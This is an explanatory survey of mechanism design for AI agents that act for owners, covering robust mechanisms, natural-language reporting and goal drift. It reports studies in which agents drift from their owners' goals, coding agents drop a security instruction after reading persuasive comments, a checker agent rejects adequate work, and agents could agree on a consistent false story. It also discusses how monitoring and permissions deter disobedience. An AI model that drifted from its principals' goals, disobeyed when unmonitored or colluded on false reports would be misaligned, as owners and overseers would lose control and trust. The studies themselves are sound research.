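A very small η slows convergence if the agents have to find the equilibrium by trial and error. When η is 0.1 and the agents take turns choosing their best replies, their distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 36 percent each round, so it falls to a hundredth of its initial size in about 10 rounds. When η is 0.01, the same reduction takes about 100 rounds, because each agent mostly follows the other.

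### Biases off the curve

The downward slope of the curve is a strong assumption, because two copies of the same model probably lean the same way. If both biases are 1, the agents agree from the start, D is zero, and both choose 11 whatever the value of η, so the rewards achieve nothing. A designer would do better to pair agents from different developers, but would still need to know how their biases are related. Bergemann and colleagues point out that biases may not lie on any curve in practice, in which case this scheme can't reach the ideal outcome. They leave open how best to link the rewards.

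The designer also has to know how strongly each agent cares about its own target. If agent 2 in the example cares twice as much as the designer assumed, both agents end up close to 10.5 when η is small. A designer who can't see θ couldn't tell from their near-agreement that the assumption was wrong.

### Mechanisms that work for any beliefs

Both constructions use detailed knowledge of the agents. In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson argued that game theory would progress through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that its analyses require. Bergemann and Morris made this idea precise in *Robust mechanism design* (2005) by asking which outcomes a designer can achieve regardless of what the agents believe about each other.

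One safe approach is to use a mechanism that is *ex post incentive compatible*, meaning that honest reporting is optimal for every agent whatever the others' types, as long as the others are honest too. Bergemann and Morris prove that this is equivalent to requiring the mechanism to work for all beliefs when the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types, or when the designer can use any payments. The equivalence can fail when payments have to balance. If each agent's payoff depends only on its own type, ex post incentive compatibility becomes strategy-proofness.

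In the auction example, this means dropping the entry fees and running an ordinary second-price auction. High-value bidders then no longer stay away because of mistaken beliefs about their rival, but the seller's average revenue falls from 8 to 6.

This requirement can be much more restrictive when one agent's information affects what an outcome is worth to another. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that when each agent's information also has several dimensions, the only deterministic rules that meet the requirement, except in special cases, choose the same outcome whatever the agents report. Agents that read long documents for their owners could easily have information of this kind.

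Allowing for only small errors about agents' beliefs, instead of all possible errors, may not give a designer more schemes to choose from. In *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021) give each type a set of possible beliefs and require honesty to be optimal under all of them. They show that when types vary continuously and the allocation rule responds to types in a regular way, even tiny sets can leave only ex post incentive-compatible auctions. Roughly, this is because every type has close neighbours whose beliefs fall within the margin of error. With only two types, as in the peer-scoring example, the types' beliefs can differ enough for the scheme to work despite a moderate error.

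Theorists also dispute how often the bets work. Crémer and McLean's result covers almost all cases with a fixed, finite number of types. But Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that this depends on which family of beliefs the theorist considers, and on whether an agent's beliefs about others determine its own preferences. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, credit Neeman with showing in 2004 that full extraction fails without this link between beliefs and preferences. The link looks weak for AI agents, because a prompt can change an agent's preferences without changing its beliefs about others.

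### Reports in natural language

All these mechanisms require an agent to report a type from a list the designer wrote in advance. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes letting agents write whatever they like. A language model then reads all the reports, chooses an outcome and sets the payments. An agent whose owner said "preferably blue" could pass this on without inventing a dollar value for the colour.

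Honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to a nearly efficient outcome under two conditions. First, given honest reports, the language model must choose outcomes that achieve, on average, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible value, for some small δ. Second, the agents' information must overlap enough to expose any single lie. If the designer will later see what happened, the lie must make the model's forecasts worse on average, and each agent is paid less as the forecast error rises. If not, the model must be able to detect that the lie is inconsistent with the other reports, and the agents are paid more when it rates the reports as more consistent.

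In one example, X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agents are asked whether they differ. Three agents each have a clue about X that is right two thirds of the time, and three others have similar clues about Y. Any single clue leaves the probability that X and Y differ at 50 percent, so nobody would have a reason to trade on theirs in a prediction market. A language model that reads all six clues can take the majority view of X and of Y and compare them. With these numbers, the result is correct about 62 percent of the time, although Della Penna describes it as correct with high probability. If one agent lies, the figure falls to 54 percent, so the liar expects a lower payment.

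If all six agents lie, however, the answer stays the same, because reversing both X and Y doesn't affect whether they differ. The agents earn the same as if they had been honest, and no agent gains by switching to the truth on its own. This second equilibrium is harmless if the designer only needs to know whether X and Y differ, but not if the designer also uses the reports about X. The payments for consistency carry a greater risk, because a group of agents could agree on a consistent false story.

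The proof is short because the second condition already states that a lie makes the forecast worse or the reports less consistent. Finding out whether a given language model meets that condition would take experiments, which the paper doesn't include. Della Penna also assumes that the agents care only about their payments and not about the outcome. That might suit experts whom a city pays for information about a building site, but not the future residents in another of the paper's examples, who describe the neighbourhood they would like to live in, or an agent that wants the blue bicycle for its owner.

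## Objectives that change after the rules are fixed

The theorems in earlier sections assume that each agent's preferences stay the same while the mechanism runs. An agent that works for weeks may violate that assumption. Its owner may change their mind, in which case a good agent's preferences change too. Or the owner's wishes may stay the same while the agent's behaviour moves away from them, which researchers call *goal drift*.

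### One auction, two kinds of change

Suppose an agent bids for its owner in a second-price auction. The owner values the item at 10, and the only rival values it at 7 and bids 7. The agent bids 10, wins and pays 7. The table shows what happens if something changes before the auction closes.

| Change | Agent's final bid | Result for the owner | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | wins and gains 3 | 100% |
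| Owner's value falls to 5, and the agent bids again | 5 | loses the auction and gains 0 | 100% |
| Owner's value falls to 5, but the agent can't bid again | 10 | wins and loses 2 | 71% |
| Owner's value stays at 10, but the agent drifts and acts as if it were 5 | 5 | loses the auction and misses a gain of 3 | 70% |

A strategy-proof rule works well when owners change their minds, and the designer only has to let agents revise their bids. An owner who now values the item at 5 does best if the agent bids 5. The rule doesn't help when an agent's preferences drift from its owner's. An agent that has drifted to valuing the item at 5 will also bid 5, even if it is allowed to revise its bid, because that is optimal for the preferences it acts on. The auction then allocates the item according to preferences that no owner holds.

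An auctioneer who sees a bid drop from 10 to 5 can't tell whether the change is acceptable adaptation or drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing the two as an open challenge.

A clock auction allows some revision automatically. If the owner's value falls to 5 while the price is at 4, the agent can stay until the price reaches 5 and then leave. But once it has left, it can't come back if the value rises again.

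### How much change an old choice can absorb

Small changes in payoffs do limited harm. Hold the other agents' messages fixed. Write u(m) for an agent's payoff from message m before the change and u′(m) for its payoff afterwards, and suppose that no payoff moves by more than ε. If m\* was the best message before the change, then for any other message m,

u′(m\*) ≥ u(m\*) − ε ≥ u(m) − ε ≥ u′(m) − 2ε.

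The agent therefore loses at most 2ε by keeping the old message. By the same steps, m\* is still the best message if it previously beat every other message by more than 2ε.

In the format game from the first section, the equilibrium where both choose A has a margin of 2, so it survives any change smaller than 1. The worse equilibrium, where both choose B, has a margin of 1, so it survives any change smaller than 1/2. The designer therefore can't count on small changes to eliminate it.

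The bound also applies to drift, with u as the payoff the agent acts on and u′ as the owner's. In a second-price auction, the owner's loss is at most ε, because losing the auction is worth 0 under both payoffs. If an agent bids 10 for an owner whose value is 9, the owner can lose at most 1. But steady drift adds up. If payoffs in the format game move by 0.05 a day in the same direction, the bound guarantees the good equilibrium for only 19 days.

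### Why small errors can still destroy full implementation

The bound shows that old equilibria survive, but a small change can also create new ones. Suppose a match on B in the format game is worth nothing, so each agent earns 2 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is still a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone also earns 0. But A is never worse than B and sometimes better, so the designer might assume that no agent chooses B, which would leave only the designed equilibrium.

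Now suppose each agent gets 0.01 when both choose B. B is then strictly better than A against an agent that chooses B, so the designer's assumption no longer rules out B. Both agents choosing B is an equilibrium with an efficiency of 0.5 percent, although no payoff has changed by more than 0.01.

Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely showed in 2003 how general this problem is. If agents have strict rankings and avoid dominated strategies like B, a designer who is certain of the payoffs can fully implement almost any designed outcome. If the guarantee must also hold when agents are very slightly unsure of the payoffs, the outcomes have to satisfy Maskin's monotonicity condition.

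Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux found in 2012 that partial implementation can also require monotonicity. They considered mechanisms that must have an equilibrium giving nearly the designed outcome even when agents' payoffs and beliefs differ slightly from those the designer assumed. Monotonicity is then necessary if the designer's model assumes that agents know one another's preferences.

Strategy-proof rules avoid part of the problem, because their honest equilibrium survives as long as each agent knows its own payoffs.

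### Reporting again in every period

Letting agents report again can give them new reasons to lie, because what they report now may affect what they can get later. Suppose two agents want the same computer this week and next. Using it is worth 5 to agent 1 each week. Using it this week is worth 4 to agent 2 and will reveal whether using it next week is worth 12 or 0 to agent 2, with equal probability.

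| User this week | Value this week | Expected value next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

Agent 2 should go first, because the computer can go back to agent 1 if the trial disappoints.

If the designer simply held a second-price auction each week, agent 1 would not bid its true value of 5 this week. If it lost, it would have a 50 percent chance of getting the computer for free next week, a chance worth 2.5. If it won, agent 2 would outbid it next week with a bid of 6. Winning this week is therefore worth only 2.5 more than losing.

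Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki solved this problem in 2010 with the *dynamic pivot mechanism*, which *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) describes as a generalisation of VCG. In each period, agents report their current information and the mechanism chooses the plan with the highest expected total value. It charges each agent for the loss its presence in that period causes the others, now and later.

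Without agent 2, agent 1 would get 5 + 5 = 10. If agent 2 used the computer this week and then left, agent 1 would get 5. So agent 2 pays the difference, 5, for a week's use worth 4 to it. If its value is 12 next week, it pays another 5 and gains 7. If its value is 0, agent 1 uses the computer and pays nothing. Agent 2's expected gain is −1 + 3.5 = 2.5, which equals what its presence adds to the total (12.5 − 10). Each agent's gain rises and falls with the total, so honesty is best in every period if the others are honest too.

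*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) describes two related mechanisms. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal's mechanism also makes the payments sum to zero, while the one by Ruggiero Cavallo and colleagues allows for agents that can't be reached in some periods. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) introduces the subject for readers who know only the one-period theory.

The dynamic pivot mechanism needs the probabilities of future changes, and a marketplace would struggle to estimate how likely an owner is to change their mind. If the chance of a value of 12 were really 1 in 10, the trial would lower the expected total from 10 to 9.7, and agent 2 would expect to lose 0.3. The mechanism also relies on agents reporting what their owners want. If the computer turns out to be worth 0 to agent 2's owner, but the agent has drifted and reports 12, the agent gets the computer and the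 owner pays 5 for it.

### Permissions as a reward for obedience

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the previous section's model, in which agents report and then act, to many periods. An agent's private type includes the objective that governs its behaviour, and this type can change, so the designer can plan for drift in the objective.

In each period, the agent reports its type, and the mechanism recommends an action and sets which tools the agent may use. The agent may learn something new before it privately chooses what to do. The mechanism determines how evidence from monitoring affects the agent's later rewards and permissions. As in the one-period model, it has to deter lying and disobedience together. Tian proves that a version of the revelation principle still holds.

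The threat of losing future permissions can encourage an agent to obey. Suppose disobeying gains an agent 2 today, while future access to its tools is worth 10 to it. If the designer withdraws access whenever monitoring detects disobedience, the threat works as long as monitoring detects at least one case in five. But if the agent's objectives drift so that access is worth only 4 to it, monitoring has to detect at least half the cases.

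The best controls on an agent don't have to loosen steadily as it proves itself. In one of Tian's worked cases, the distortion caused by the agent's initial private information shrinks each period, but the distortion caused by hidden actions may not.

### How far agents drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They gave the agent standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and showed it emails and news articles in favour of the other goal. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks, compared with a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent scored 0.2.

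When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. More forceful instructions significantly reduced drift for every model.

Agents drifted more from their original goal when they had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. The agents may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier actions, though the evidence is only suggestive.

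*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Most models recovered better in a second simulation, where they set the order of patients in an emergency room. A firm that gives a new model an old bidding agent's history could pass on that agent's drift.

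Tian's mechanisms rely on agents to report their objectives, and some evidence suggests that they can. In Arike and colleagues' hardest test, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal when asked. But Menon and colleagues saw agents that identified the right goal and still failed to sell the wrong stocks. So even if reports are honest, the mechanism also has to check what agents do.

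Other participants may have reasons to cause drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) instructed coding agents to favour efficiency over a security check, then placed comments in the code that argued for security. By the ninth of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in all ten runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. There was little drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency. A rival bidder could likewise write messages that appeal to values an agent acquired in training. Strategy-proof rules would not remove the gain from doing this, because they only remove the gain from misreporting one's own preferences.

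Drift can also happen without outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams where an agent puts its own role above the shared task, as when a checker rejects work that is already good enough. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates, but does not measure, how an agent that repeatedly summarises its notes could turn a mild preference into a strong one. The owner who wanted a bicycle, "preferably blue", might end up with an agent that refuses every other colour.

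### When agents miss a change of mind

An agent can also fail its owner by not adopting a new objective. Menon and colleagues told agents to maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the standing instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did when it used extended reasoning. In the auction above, an agent that missed such a change would keep bidding 10 even if the rules allowed it to bid again.

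In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes. A simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements for tasks such as writing code or querying a database. When eight recent models received the final requirements in a single message, they fully solved 58 to 64 percent of the tasks. In the dialogues with the most revisions, they solved 18 to 26 percent.

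The length of the conversation explains little of this. Dialogues of the same length averaged 0.73 without revisions and 0.47 with them, while a single message averaged 0.78. In another test, giving the agent an exact list of the current requirements raised its average score from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below the score for a single message. The old dialogue seems to interfere even when the agent has the right list. An owner who changes their mind may therefore do better to start a new conversation than to correct the old one. A marketplace could also ask for a complete new instruction before each binding bid.

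### Preferences that depend on the prompt or the model

An agent's choices can change even if its owner's wishes and instructions don't. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that these choices vary with the order of the options, the persona in the prompt, the reasoning settings and how researchers ask the question. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that reasoning models are less sensitive to such details than conversational ones.

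*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on choices between investments without telling them how much risk to take. The models mostly ranked the investments consistently, but changing an option's position or adding a clearly worse option changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another. Order mattered only when the model was close to indifferent. This fits the 2ε bound, since a small shift in payoffs can change a choice only where the margin between options is small.

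Switching models can cause a larger shift. All twelve models were averse to risk, but the estimated strength of that aversion varied almost fourfold. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another has an expected return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30. According to the fitted formula, Qwen 3 8B would choose the second and Ministral 3 8B the first. An owner who says nothing about risk could therefore get a different investment policy by changing models.

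Updating a model can also change its choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated shop where agents bought for customers with no stated requirements. When Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from a preview version to the official release, demand shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found significant differences between model versions in loss aversion but not in risk aversion.

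An update to a model simultaneously changes every agent that runs on it. A mechanism that relies on the agents' errors being independent could fail suddenly, even though no owner has changed an instruction.

### The "LLM-rationality" model

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (May 2026) argues that VCG fails for language models because their preferences depend on their prompts. In Guo's "LLM-rationality" model, an agent can look only a limited number of steps ahead, sometimes makes mistakes within that range, and has values that depend on its prompt. Guo claims that for any payments, some combination of prompts gives an agent a reason to lie.

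The proof doesn't support this claim, because it reverses the sign of the VCG payment. Suppose an item is worth 5 to a bidder and the rival bids 7. Under the usual rule, a bidder who exaggerates and wins pays 7 and loses 2. With the sign reversed, the winner would receive 7 and gain 12, so even a bidder with fixed preferences would exaggerate. With the correct sign, the lie in Guo's proof gains nothing, since VCG already chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy whichever prompt the agent has. The difficulty is that the prompt may lead the agent to a valuation its owner doesn't share.

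Guo also reports how often changing the prompt reverses a model's preferences and how often models make ordinary strategic mistakes, based on 500 instances from a game benchmark.

| Model | Preference reversals | Strategic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.015 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4 | 0.019 | 0.138 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.027 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.031 | 0.176 |

Prompt reversals appear to be the smaller problem, since ordinary mistakes make up 85 to 88 percent of each model's total. Low rates could still matter in repeated use. If each auction had an independent 1.9 percent chance of a reversal, the chance of at least one in 30 auctions would be 44 percent.

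The reversal rates also conflict with the thesis's assumptions. Guo bounds the reversal rate by T(σ/δ)², where T is the number of decisions, σ measures how far prompts shift the agent's values, and δ is the smallest margin in favour of honesty. With the thesis's limits of 10 for T and 0.05 for σ/δ, the bound is 0.025, and the rates for Mixtral and Llama both exceed it.

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead of VCG. This may be good advice for a different reason, since clock auctions reduced bidding errors in the models Zhu and colleagues tested. But a clock auction can't correct drift either, because an agent whose value has drifted will still drop out at the wrong price.

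### Drift inside a mechanism

None of the drift experiments described here took place inside a designed mechanism such as an auction or a matching procedure, and the mechanism experiments in the earlier sections did not measure whether agents drifted from their owners' goals. The closest evidence comes from the pricing experiment in which researchers replaced an agent's notes partway through, which slightly changed its next price. It is therefore unclear how often drift would change who wins an auction, or whether the resulting losses would lead an agent to correct itself.

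A repeated second-price auction would be a simple way to test whether agents can tell a real change in their owner's objectives from a rival's persuasion. Researchers could assign each owner a value for the item, change some of those values halfway through, and have rivals send persuasive messages to the agents whose owners' values stayed the same. Comparing each bid with the owner's current value would show how often agents missed a real change and, separately, how often their bids moved away from that value when it hadn't changed.
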